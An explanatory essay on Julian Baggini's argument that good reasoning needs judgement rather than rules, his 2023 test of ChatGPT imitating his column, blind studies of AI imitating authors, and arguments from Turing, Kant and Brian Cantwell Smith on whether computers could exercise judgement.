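# Julian Baggini on what AI reveals about human reasoning

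## Why Baggini says reasoning needs judgement

Julian Baggini is a British philosopher who earned a doctorate, decided against an academic career and co-founded *The Philosophers' Magazine*, as he told Samuel McKee in *Cultivating epistemic virtue* (2025). He writes for general readers. In *The Edge of Reason* (2016) and *How to Think Like a Philosopher* (2023), he argues that good reasoning depends on judgement and cannot be reduced to following rules.

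In March 2023 Baggini made a similar point about ChatGPT, remarking that human thinking at its best has no algorithm. The argument behind that remark is about people and is much older than ChatGPT. *Philosophical autobiography* (2002), his paper on what philosophers reveal when they tell their life stories, already discussed the place of personal judgement beside objective rationality.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads to a result without requiring any decisions. Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others is an old example. With 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A clerk who follows these steps without knowing what they are for will get the same answer as a mathematician.

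A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a less clear case. Its developers have a program predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, and after each round the program slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and solve problems. The finished model runs as a long series of exact additions and multiplications, so in one sense it is an algorithm, but nobody could get advice on how to think by reading those steps.

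Here, a recipe is a stated set of steps that a person could follow to a correct result without using judgement. A computation is any process that a computer could carry out step by step, whether or not anyone could state it as a recipe for good thinking. Euclid's method is both, while a language model is a computation for which nobody has the recipe. Baggini told Nigel Warburton, in *The best books on How To Think (Like a Philosopher)*, that philosophy has no algorithm for generating good arguments. He was talking about a recipe, a method that someone might learn and then apply to "churn out the philosophy". Whether his argument also counts against computation is a separate question.

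### The argument of *The Edge of Reason*

Baggini wrote *The Edge of Reason* (2016) to defend reason, which he thought its admirers had harmed. Philosophers had hoped to establish everything people need to know, including how to live, on certain facts and principles of logic alone. In a publisher's interview about the book, he called this "a failed project". He argued that when the failure became plain, people made the opposite mistake and concluded that reason was worth very little.

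He traces the inflated picture to four myths he finds in Plato. The first, and the one that matters here, is that reason is purely objective and needs no subjective judgement. The others are that reason should be the chief guide of the soul, that it can supply our fundamental reasons for acting, and that a society could rest on perfectly rational principles. The passage appears on Quotewise's page of Baggini quotations, which does not name the works they come from, but it matches the plan of *The Edge of Reason*, whose four parts are titled "The Judge", "The Guide", "The Motivator" and "The King".

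On the same Quotewise page, Baggini defines judgement as "a cognitive faculty required to reach conclusions or form theories" whose truth or falsity facts and logic alone cannot determine. He thinks moral philosophy provides the clearest examples. In an example from a neighbouring passage, a neuroscientist may be able to explain why heartbreak hurts so much, but that explanation cannot settle whether love is worth the risk.

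The definition is mostly negative. It marks out where judgement operates, in the space that facts and logic leave open, and on its own it would let in any hunch. So a good deal depends on the other half of the account, which is Baggini's description of what a reason has to be like. He wants a notion of reason "thin" enough for people of very different outlooks to share. The blog Reading the Markets, in *Baggini, The Edge of Reason* (2016), quotes his formula for rational argument: it is "simply the process of giving and assessing objective reasons for belief". Cornwall (2017), in a review, *The Edge of Reason (Julian Baggini)*, lists the five marks by which the book identifies an objective reason. Baggini had explained the same five in *Who Loses in the Truth Wars?*, an essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels that grew out of a talk he gave in 2004:

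1. Comprehensibility. Other people can in principle understand the reason, even if it takes them effort.
2. Assessability. They can also judge whether it is a good one. If I tell you that I have infallible knowledge and that you could not possibly know why, you understand my claim but have no way to check it.
3. Defeasibility. The reason is open to defeat by new evidence or a better argument. A person who puts a principle beyond all doubt has turned it into dogma.
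4. Interest-neutrality. Its force does not depend on the goals or values of whoever is considering it.
5. Compulsion. Someone who understands a strong reason feels pressed to accept it, and does not just decide whether to agree.

Under the fourth mark, reasoning can still take account of what people want. Baggini told his publisher that the objective grounds for a belief can include truths about our desires and emotional needs. For example, if a medicine would relieve your pain, that is a reason for you to take it, and a stranger with no stake in your comfort can see that. Baggini finds the fifth mark the "most elusive", and it causes problems later.

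### Why facts and logic leave a choice

Baggini agrees that science is rational inquiry at its best, but he denies that scientists follow a single method. Science looks like the hardest case for his view that reasoning needs judgement, because people would most expect evidence alone to settle questions there. In a line that Cornwall quotes, he calls rationality "a complicated, somewhat messy capacity".

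One of Baggini's arguments responds to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must imply predictions that could turn out wrong. Baggini uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that a theory hardly ever implies a prediction by itself. It also needs auxiliary statements about the instruments, the starting conditions, and what else is or isn't nearby. If the prediction fails, we can deduce that the theory or at least one of these statements is false, but not which.

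In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and some astronomers again proposed a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. The two cases were logically the same. Astronomers had respectable reasons for their choices in both, but no rule about failed predictions would have told them to keep the theory for Uranus and drop it for Mercury.

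A smaller example, which is not Baggini's, makes it possible to see exactly how wide the gap is. Suppose that someone has measured three points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and wants to know what happens at x = 4. The obvious rule is

y = x,

which predicts 4. But the rule

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits just as well. At each measured point one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes. At x = 4 the term is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the prediction is 10. Nor are these the only candidates. Multiply the extra term by any constant c and the curve still passes through all three points, while the prediction becomes 4 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A fourth measurement would eliminate all but one of these curves, but anyone could then add a fourth bracket and start again.

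The natural objection is that a formal preference for simplicity makes judgement unnecessary here. For example, a computer can apply the rule of choosing the curve with the lowest power of x, which selects the straight line.

Simplicity can decide which curve to draw through the three points, but someone first has to choose how to measure it, and different measures give different rankings. For example, y = 3x² − 7x + 2 is simpler than y = x¹⁰⁰ if we measure by highest power, but more complicated if we measure by length of formula. The ranking also depends on which quantities we start from. If we define a new quantity z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the complicated curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) becomes z = x, and the straight line y = x becomes z = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Almost everyone will feel that y is the natural quantity and z is contrived, and they are very probably right,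 but nothing in the three points shows this.

A defender of formal rules might say that we should use whichever measure has predicted best in the past. This is a good reason in Baggini's sense, since others can assess it and new results could overturn it, but we still have to decide which past cases resemble the present one. The example shows only that the data and deductive logic do not determine the answer. The choice may still be easy, and scientists need not make it afresh each time. Once a scientist has settled on a measure, a program can apply it to a million curves.

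In philosophy, there is usually no further measurement that could settle a question. Baggini calls the need for judgement "philosophy's dirty secret", and an argument from his later book *How To Think Like A Philosopher*, described in Susan Flockhart's review, illustrates this. People often say that you cannot put a price on a human life. If they mean it, it seems to follow that societies should stop paying for public libraries and private treats, and spend everything on relieving suffering. One reader finds this absurd and concludes that the starting principle was wrong, a move philosophers call a *reductio ad absurdum*. Another "bites the bullet" and accepts the conclusion. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that the rich owe far more to the poor, came close to this in a 1998 conversation with Baggini, saying that we should give at least until giving more would begin to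 cause serious suffering to ourselves or our dependents.

The two readers can agree about every step. A valid argument rules out only accepting the premises while denying the conclusion. Whether each reader keeps or abandons the premises depends on their relative confidence in the principle and in the feeling of absurdity, and more logic will not supply that confidence.

Cornwall reports that Baggini is a coherentist, meaning that he thinks beliefs support one another and do not rest on unshakeable foundations. An argument against one belief therefore challenges many, and a person has some freedom to choose which to revise. For this reason, Baggini holds that reason alone cannot end debates such as those about God.

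Philosophers sometimes offer no argument at all. Reading the Markets quotes a passage in which Baggini discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's reply to a sceptic who doubts that there is a hand in front of him. Wittgenstein tells the sceptic to look closer. Baggini calls this "attending" and considers it the clearest case of philosophers relying on something beyond what logic and evidence dictate.

### Habits of thinking in the later book

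*The Edge of Reason* leaves open what a book could teach about reasoning well if there is no recipe for it. Seven years later, in *How to Think like a Philosopher* (2023), Baggini answers that people can cultivate the character of a good reasoner. The book has twelve principles, including "pay attention", "watch your steps", "follow the facts", "lose your ego" and "think for yourself, not by yourself", which he intends as reminders more than instructions. In a review called *Philosophy for the People*, Alexander Raubo notes that Baggini professes to be a "virtue epistemologist", someone who explains good thinking through the qualities of the thinker. Baggini had earlier co-written *The Philosopher's Toolkit*, a handbook of argumentative techniques, and Raubo presents the new book as a complement to it, on the skill of using those techniques well.

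Baggini gave Warburton an example of why the tools of reasoning are not enough. A paper in *The Lancet* by the doctor Andrew Wakefield set off the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. It later emerged that people who wanted to sue the vaccine's makers had funded him. A philosopher who had written a good book on reasoning objected that the funding was irrelevant. He said that judging an argument by its origin is the "genetic fallacy", and that one should look only at the scientific evidence. Baggini replies that the rule is real but the philosopher misapplied it, because in experimental science a funder's interests can bias the results or tempt someone to fabricate them. The source of the money therefore affects how far to trust the data.

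The rule is better with an exception: ignore where an argument comes from, unless its origin affects the reliability of the evidence. But someone still has to decide whether it does in a particular case, and the rule doesn't help with that. Euclid's method doesn't have this problem, because "divide and keep the remainder" leaves nothing to interpret.

In his own summary of *How to Think Like a Philosopher* for the Next Big Idea Club, Baggini draws what he calls a meta-principle from Aristotle and Confucius, that most virtues, including those of thinking, lie between an excess and a deficiency. A thinker can be too vague or offer bogus precision, and can be too dismissive of an opposing view or too understanding of it. Every piece of advice in the book therefore comes with a warning against following it slavishly. For instance, Baggini advises following the argument wherever it leads, but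 not into absurdity. He compares thinking to driving. Nearly all motorists know the speed limits and how to change gear, and the good ones differ from the rest mostly in how much care they take.

Advice to be precise, but not too precise, cannot be wrong, but it gives little help to a reader who does not already sense where the mean lies. In *Thinking Doesn't Stop at the Church Door*, a hostile review for the magazine First Things, John Wilson calls the chapter on paying attention "pretty thin gruel". Baggini could fairly answer that if he is right about judgement, no book could offer much more.

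Baggini's advice is to "think for yourself, not by yourself". He cites experiments in which people solve many logical tasks better in groups than alone. To guard against conformity, he recommends that leaders hold back, that separate groups work on the same problem, and that people look for views from outside their own circle. The individual still has to decide. He told Warburton that we do not respect someone who answers an ethical or political question by saying that Kant was cleverer and so must be right. Each of us ends up relying on our own judgement, which Baggini admits is rather arrogant, and he thinks this gives us a moral responsibility to judge as well as we can. He calls this "an ethical imperative", as quoted in the Irish Times's *How to Think Like a Philosopher review* (2023).

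### The charge that judgement is arbitrary

When facts and logic don't settle a question, a person could believe whatever they already wanted to and call it judgement. Jane O'Grady comes close to this worry in a friendly *Financial Times* review of Baggini's *The Edge of Reason*. On her reading, the outcome of our reasoning ultimately depends on what "we feel compelled to accept as objective", not on objective truth. But bigots also feel compelled to accept their prejudices as objective.

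Baggini answers that compulsion is only one of the five marks, and the reasons for a judgement must have the other four too. He wants a thin conception of reason, but not one so thin that mere insistence counts as an argument. An employer, for example, might reject an applicant and call it a matter of judgement. If the reason is that she has never managed a budget, others can check it, and her records might refute it. If the reason is that she is "not one of us", people who don't share the employer's tastes have no reason to accept it. In the 2004 essay, Baggini applies the marks to religion and finds that many believers meet all five, but fundamentalists do not, because they treat their beliefs as certain and hold that only God can assess them.

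This deals with the crude cases. It works less well against a prejudice that a whole community shares, because the people who assess the reason will find it as compelling as the person who gave it. Baggini knows this, and his summary of the later book opens by observing that racism and misogyny persist even though almost everyone has accepted the principle of equal rights for decades, and that the trouble was never a shortage of good arguments. His remedies, closer attention and more varied critics, are sensible, but they make the quality of a person's judgement depend a good deal on the company they keep. A fixed rule at least treats like cases alike, and outsiders can inspect it in advance. Baggini can reply that rules can also excuse poor reasoning, as in the Wakefield episode, where a rule allowed a competent philosopher to dismiss a relevant fact. That seems right, so neither rules nor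 judgement can guarantee sound reasoning.

The marks themselves are open to dispute. *The Doomed Project of 'Smart Thinking'*, in ArtReview, rejects the assumption that philosophy should help people to think clearly, though it does not attack judgement. Its critic follows the German social theorist Theodor Adorno, who held that philosophy tries to say what cannot be said and must therefore verge on nonsense. Baggini maintains that when serious thinkers are incomprehensible it is almost always "a failure of execution, not a success born of intent". If Adorno is right, some of them intend it, and comprehensibility is a standard that philosophers in one tradition apply to those in another who do not share it.

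Wilson's sharpest complaint in First Things is about Baggini's judgement of Michael Dummett, a philosopher of language and practising Catholic. The moral philosopher Philippa Foot once asked Dummett what happened when his argument went one way and his religious belief the other. Dummett replied that if you knew something was true, other things would have to fit with it. Baggini comments that for Dummett philosophical doubt "stopped at the church door". Wilson finds this patronising, especially from an author who has just told his readers to question their own questions.

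Wilson has a point, and Baggini's own theory strengthens it. A coherentist thinks that everybody pressed by an argument holds on to one belief and adjusts others to fit. Baggini's criticism works only if Dummett would have let nothing count against his faith, but the remark to Foot could equally have come from a man who was merely very sure. Baggini does doubt his own reasoning in the same way elsewhere in the book. Flockhart notes that Baggini admits past mistakes, including conclusions he had published about the morality of the 2003 Iraq War.

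## What Baggini concluded from ChatGPT's imitation of him

By early 2023, AI systems could produce words and images uncannily like those of particular people. In *On ChatGPT, predictably*, a newsletter of 18 March 2023, Baggini wondered how predictable his own thoughts and words were. He asked ChatGPT for "an op-ed column by Julian Baggini" on whether ChatGPT was overhyped, then published the result with seven notes he had added.

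The column has eight short paragraphs and opens with the words "As a philosopher and writer". It describes ChatGPT as a significant breakthrough but criticizes many people for treating it as a magical oracle or a replacement for human writers. According to the column, ChatGPT has limitations and biases, lacks a nuanced understanding of human emotion, and cannot produce truly original ideas. The column therefore recommends using it to support human creativity and says its value will depend on how people choose to use it.

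Baggini recognised some of this as his own. He credited ChatGPT with questioning the hype, since he usually writes when he thinks received wisdom is lacking and he likes to deflate big claims. He also credited it with ending on how people use the technology. He was most impressed by the early concession that ChatGPT is remarkable. He tries to give the strongest case against his own view, and often starts with it, so this seemed to him "an authentically Baggini move".

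The voice was wrong, though. Baggini doesn't tend to announce himself as a philosopher, and he suspected that too little of his work was online for ChatGPT to mimic his style, adding that maybe he didn't have one. The middle of the column disappointed him more. He might have made the same general points, but so might everyone else. They read like notes he would have developed or rejected as banal, and he called the result "Baggini-lite".

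Baggini's sixth note concerns the sentence about ChatGPT's inability to produce original ideas. He objected that ChatGPT had stopped where he "would just have got started". He did not call the sentence false, but thought it might not stay true because the technology was changing so quickly. He would have gone on to ask what happens if, or when, programs have original thoughts, and he thought it complacent to take comfort from what they could not yet do. This sentence, the column's most sceptical about AI, is not evidence that Baggini is a sceptic, since ChatGPT wrote it and he found it uninteresting.

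### The "no algorithm" remark

Baggini's impression, which he called "perhaps self-serving", was that ChatGPT could not write as good a column as his because it could only rehash what he had already said. He thinks a serious thinker who sits down to write does more than consult existing beliefs and develops the thought further. It seems to him that human thinking, "at its best at least", is still better than AI because there is no algorithm for it.

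The word "still" limits the claim to March 2023, and "at its best" excludes much of what people write. Baggini says that some people, whom he doesn't name, seem to write as though they were AI programs, rearranging old ideas in new orders. He describes the generic parts of the column as himself "on auto-pilot". So his contrast is mainly between thinking something through and repeating it, and he finds both among human writers.

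Baggini guessed that the lack of an algorithm also helps to explain why ChatGPT was so bad at humour. John Crace had written a parody of Baggini's book *The Virtues of the Table*, which Baggini found funny mainly because Crace had picked out very specific things to exaggerate, rather than because the mimicry was accurate. ChatGPT produced a joke about a philosopher who won't sit down because he thinks chairs are abstract concepts. A parodist has to decide which of an author's habits are ridiculous. That looks like a small case of judgement in Baggini's sense, since a list of the habits can't determine which ones to choose, but other readers can see whether the parodist chose well.

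Baggini still would not rule out that a future AI could write a better Baggini column than he can, or a tenth symphony better than Beethoven's nine.

### Why Baggini thinks predictability is no loss

Baggini argues that there was never anything to fear in that prospect, though many writers would find it alarming. He takes the argument from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume was a naturalist, meaning that he saw human beings, including their thoughts, as wholly part of the natural world of cause and effect. He held that motives lead to voluntary actions as regularly as causes lead to effects elsewhere in nature.

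Hume adds that everyone already accepts this, as the way people treat each other shows. We count on our friends to stay much as they have been. If an obliging person gives an irritable answer, we assume there is a reason, and Hume suggests a toothache or a missed dinner. He compares people to the weather, which follows steady principles that are hard to discover.

Baggini thinks we should be glad of this regularity, because without it nobody would have a constant character or skills to rely on. The less predictable we are, the more random the causes of what we do and believe, and he sees no value in generating thoughts at random. He had made a similar argument about free will some years earlier. Malik (2015), in *On freedom and free will*, a review of Baggini's book *Freedom Regained*, reports that Baggini rejects attempts to rescue free will with quantum physics or chaos theory, because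 a choice that came from the equivalent of a coin toss would not be free.

Baggini therefore says it might be a good thing if ChatGPT could one day write the newsletter for him, because people would have to face what Hume said about them. If a program could learn from a writer's old columns and produce the next one perfectly, the columns must have followed regularities. Those regularities existed before the program did, and the writer was still thinking, choosing and caring about the result. So the imitation doesn't diminish the writer, though the writer may have to give up the belief that human thought stands outside nature.

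The argument is lopsided, because a failed imitation would not be evidence against Hume. He never claimed that anyone could predict an action without knowing the person's circumstances, and ChatGPT had no information about whether Baggini had eaten, for example. Even a perfect imitation would not show whether the program works anything like Baggini does, since different processes can produce the same text.

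It is also easier to write a column that Baggini might have written than to predict the one he will write, because the program only has to produce one plausible piece on a subject somebody else has chosen. Baggini touches on this in his first note, where he jokes that readers who like the imitation should unsubscribe and ask ChatGPT for columns, but points out that they would then miss any subject he had been thinking about and they had not.

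Baggini can believe that people are predictable in principle without trusting actual predictions, and Hume's comparison with the weather is consistent with both views. In 2026 he reviewed *Prophecy*, Carissa Véliz's book about prediction and power, for *The Wall Street Journal*. In the extracts on Book Marks' *Prophecy* page, he credits Véliz with showing why most forecasts deserve the scepticism that people now reserve for prophets.

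### How much one column can show

Baggini's experiment was tiny, and he did not claim otherwise. He used one prompt and printed one answer. The prompt was a single sentence that included no samples of his writing and did not ask for an unexpected argument. A human ghostwriter given the same instructions might well have written something generic too. Baggini also did not say which version of ChatGPT he used, and OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, to paying users only four days before.

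Baggini also knew that he was reading a machine's work, which can change a reader's verdict. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), from the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, describes research in which people rated AI-assisted creative writing as less authentic and less enjoyable even when the text was identical. Baggini knows his own habits better than anyone, but he also had more reason than most people to hope that an imitation of him would fall short.

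Baggini's bias may also have worked in ChatGPT's favour, since he was perhaps too generous when he called its opening authentically his. Opinion writers very often concede the other side's strengths before they criticise it, so ChatGPT could have written that opening without knowing anything about him.

The newsletter offers a better comparison than the notes do, because it is a column about ChatGPT by the real Baggini. He moves from the hype to Hume, toothache and the worthlessness of being random, while ChatGPT's column doesn't develop its ideas in a comparable way. He describes this same difference in his sixth note. But a reader of *Freedom Regained* could have guessed that he would see nothing to envy in randomness. He had made that argument eight years earlier, and in 2023 he applied it to a machine that imitates people. Plenty of good thinking applies old arguments to new subjects,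 so it is hard to say exactly where reheating old ideas stops.

### Blind tests of imitation

In a fairer test, the judges would not know who wrote each answer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had already run such a test on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, and a draft of their paper, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), was public six weeks before Baggini's newsletter. They trained GPT-3, an older model from OpenAI, further on Dennett's writings. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions and collected four answers from the model to each. Participants who tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five would succeed 20% of the time by guessing.

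The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people with no special background did little better than chance at distinguishing the model's answers from those of "an actual human philosopher".

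A rough calculation shows how often the experts really knew. Suppose that an expert either recognised Dennett's answer, with probability r, or guessed blindly among the five. Then

r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.51,

and r is about 0.39. The expected score of 80% would have required 0.75. Some experts presumably ruled out one or two answers and guessed among the rest, in which case outright recognition was rarer still.

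GPT-3 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They still count against relying on anyone's unaided sense that a text is fake. They count less against Baggini's explanation, because a model that skilfully reused Dennett's ideas would fool experts by producing the kind of thing he had said before.

Baggini had suspected that ChatGPT had too little of his work to go on. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested what happens when a model gets more. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to compete with AI at imitating 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. In one condition, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked from the same instructions as the human writers, which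 contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. In the other, the researchers trained a separate version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. (The writers never judged their own.) Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 8.16, for example, means that the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the probability of choosing the AI passage, the ratio equals (p/(1 − p))², which makes p about 74%. Converted in this way, the results look like this:

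| How often readers chose the AI passage | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, judging style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, judging quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, judging style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, judging quality | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers had a low opinion of the AI that was given only instructions, which fits Baggini's reaction to his column. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of that opinion to clichés. Training the AI on the author's books removed most of its telltale habits, and the same readers then preferred the AI. How much the author had published made almost no difference within the range the study covered, so Baggini was probably wrong to think he had published too little for a good imitation.

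The AI was competing only with other imitators here, however, not with the authors themselves. The instructions also specified the content of each passage, so neither side had to decide what to say. Baggini's main complaint was about that decision. He thought ChatGPT had stopped in the wrong place, a mistake that a writer following an outline cannot make.

The novelist Vauhini Vara did compete with an imitation of herself, after talking Chakrabarty into letting her take on a model trained on her work. She describes the outcome in Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*. Karan Mahajan, a fellow novelist who has read her for about twenty years, could not tell her passages from the model's. Vara prides herself on doing something new in every project, and it hurt her that the model could imitate a book she had not yet published. But the model, too, had worked from a description of her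 text, and she had chosen a couple of the passages because she thought they might pass for AI.

A model can also imitate an author by copying, which would be literal reheating. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) checked for this with the Jaccard score, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that appears in either. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged more than 0.9 on its closest matches, even when instructed not to copy, so much of its apparent skill was reuse. The same instructions lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro from 0.294 to 0.095. Claude Opus, which came second overall, also had fairly low overlap and seems to have picked up the authors' styles without reusing their sentences. The human authors scored 0.330 when compared with their own other writing, which was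 higher than GPT 5.2 Pro's score with or without the instructions.

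## Whether a computer could exercise judgement

Baggini's remark that human thinking at its best has no algorithm can mean either that nobody could write down a procedure for good thinking or that no computation could produce it. Only the second reading would mean that a computer could not exercise judgement.

A programmer can turn any recipe into a computation, because the steps of a recipe need no judgement and a machine can carry them out. So if no computation could produce good thinking, there would be no recipe for it either. But the lack of a recipe wouldn't show that no computation could produce good thinking, since a process that isn't a recipe may still be a computation.

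In principle, any computation is a recipe, because a person with a pencil could carry it out. But a language model with 100 billion internal numbers performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. At one operation a second, without sleep, the person would need more than 6,000 years per word and would learn nothing about how to think, so this isn't the kind of method Baggini has in mind.

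The arguments in Baggini's books support only the claim about recipes. Facts and logic often leave several conclusions open to any reasoner, whatever it is made of. A person who draws a straight line through three points relies on a preference for simple curves that isn't in the points. A program that draws the same line also relies on a preference, which comes from its design or training. The person's preference came from evolution, schooling and experience, but the example doesn't show that judgement requires a preference from those sources.

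Baggini's naturalism doesn't support the claim about computation either. If human thoughts belong to the ordinary world of cause and effect, as he and Hume hold, then at least one physical system, the brain, exercises judgement. A computer still might not be able to, since brains may do something that no program can reproduce. But a naturalist who believes they do has to explain what that something is without appealing to a faculty outside nature.

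### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered what he called "the argument from informality of behaviour". He first conceded that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every possible situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. The driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause another difficulty later.

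Turing's opponent then argues that if people had a definite set of rules for their lives, they would be no better than machines, but that they have no such rules and so cannot be machines. This repeats the mistake about dogs and animals. Having such rules would be one way to be a machine, but there may be others.

Turing suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and they hold whether or not the person knows them. Turing's example is "if you pinch him he will squeak".

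The logic improves if the opponent talks about laws of behaviour throughout, because Turing accepts that a being is some sort of machine if and only if such laws govern it. But then the opponent has to show that no such laws exist. We discover them by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough.

Alan Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Asking one question every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about 16 billion of the roughly ten thousand trillion possibilities, or fewer than two in a million. An observer might never find the program's rules, even though the computer would be following them exactly.

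When Baggini looks at his best work and finds no algorithm in it, he has good evidence that he wasn't following a recipe, but very little about whether his brain was carrying out a computation, because introspection wouldn't reveal one. Daniel Dennett made a related point in *There are plenty of philosophers who would drum me out* (2023), Baggini's interview with him for the magazine Prospect. Dennett said that people cannot control their thoughts directly and mostly depend on "whatever the brain throws at us next".

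Turing had only answered an argument against thinking machines, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them. He also thought that the brain was not a digital machine. But he pointed out that a digital computer can give the right sort of answer without giving the same one. A differential analyser, which calculates with continuously varying quantities, might be slightly off when calculating π. A digital computer couldn't predict the exact error, but it could pass for the analyser by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with suitable probabilities. Similarly, a computer with judgement could reach different conclusions from Baggini's, as long as it had equally good reasons for them.

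### The regress of rules

Turing's opponent relied on situations that the rules don't cover. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), had argued that people need judgement even when they have a good rule, because they have to recognise which cases it fits. Any further rule for recognising those cases would also take judgement to apply. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can develop only through practice, not teaching, and that a doctor may know every rule of medicine and still misapply them to a patient.

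In the Wakefield case, someone had to judge whether the funders' interests affected the reliability of the evidence. Suppose we add a rule that they affect it whenever a funder stands to gain from the result. Someone then has to decide what counts as a gain, and whether welcome publicity for a charity is one. Unless the rules go on forever, a person eventually has to use judgement to apply one without a further rule.

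This argument is convincing about people, and it explains why nobody could complete a recipe for good thinking. But it doesn't apply to computers, which execute instructions without interpreting them. If it did, no computer could run, because it would need endless further instructions before carrying out the first. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and the heating comes on. No definition of "cold" is involved. Similarly, in a computer's processor, the voltages that encode an instruction cause the next set of voltages, so no further rule is needed to interpret the instruction.

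The regress must stop somewhere in people too. A good doctor sees that a rule fits her patient without looking up another rule, and if naturalism is true, her seeing it is a causal process in her brain. The regress shows that judgement can't consist entirely of consulting rules, but it leaves open whether a computer could carry out the underlying process.

A defender of the regress argument can reply that executing a rule isn't the same as applying it correctly. A thermostat above a radiator will switch off the heating while the rest of the house stays cold. Every part has worked, and this counts as a failure only because the people in the house wanted to be warm. On this view, the standard of correctness always comes from the people who use the machine, and so does the judgement. This is a serious point, but it is about purposes, whereas the regress argument was about rules.

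### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Turing saw that a reasoning machine would need more than valid rules. At each stage of a logical argument, the rules permit a very large number of next steps, and the choices "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though not between a sound reasoner and a fallacious one. The ability to choose well is close to what Baggini means by judgement. Turing thought that people could give the machine some principles for making these choices and that it could work out others from experience.

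Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He argued that learning would change only lesser, temporary rules, while the machine's basic rules of operation stayed fixed. This was his answer to the apparent paradox that a machine's rules could change even though they are supposed to determine everything it does.

A very small example, which is not Turing's, shows how this works. A program has to decide whether to distrust a study. Let a be 1 if the funder stands to gain from the result and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if outsiders cannot check the data and 0 if they can. The program distrusts the study when

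w₁a + w₂b + c > 0,

where w₁, w₂ and c all start at zero. A teacher wants it to distrust a study only if a and b are both 1, but never tells it so. Instead the teacher goes through the four possible cases repeatedly and marks each answer right or wrong. When the program wrongly trusts a study, it adds 1 to c and to the weight of each feature that is present. When it wrongly distrusts one, it subtracts 1 from the same numbers. If the cases come in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), the program makes ten corrections and then no more mistakes. By then its test is

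2a + b − 2 > 0,

which holds only when a and b are both 1.

The programmer wrote the procedure for correcting mistakes but not the final test, which the procedure produced. The test is also misleading, because the order of the cases is the only reason it seems to give the funder's interests twice as much weight as the missing data. If the teacher swaps (0,1) and (1,0), the 2 moves to b. A language model has billions of such numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of what they do. Turing expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside.

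The regress argument has little force against such a network, because the network doesn't have to find a written rule and decide whether it fits. It computes its answer from everything in the description of the case, so features that nobody thought to list can affect the answer.

A sceptic can say that the judgement in the small example was the teacher's, and that a language model has similarly absorbed the judgement of the millions of people whose writing it trained on. But children also learn from other people's corrections, and we credit them with judgement of their own once they can handle cases nobody has shown them. Baggini doesn't compare training a network with cultivating habits of thought, but his emphasis on habits makes a network that learns from examples a better candidate for judgement than a program written rule by rule.

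### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who died in 2025, denied that AI has judgement, but not because it lacks written rules. He thought neural networks succeed partly because they work with far more detail than human concepts can capture. Joshua Schrier notes in a review of Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, that Smith did not think the obstacle was a shortage of computing power either.

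Smith called what computers do "reckoning". A reckoning system manipulates representations, perhaps brilliantly, without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He defined judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought" (a phrase that appears in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*) grounded in ethical commitment. A thinker with judgement can tell things from representations of them, and the actual from the possible, and must care about these differences because something is at stake.

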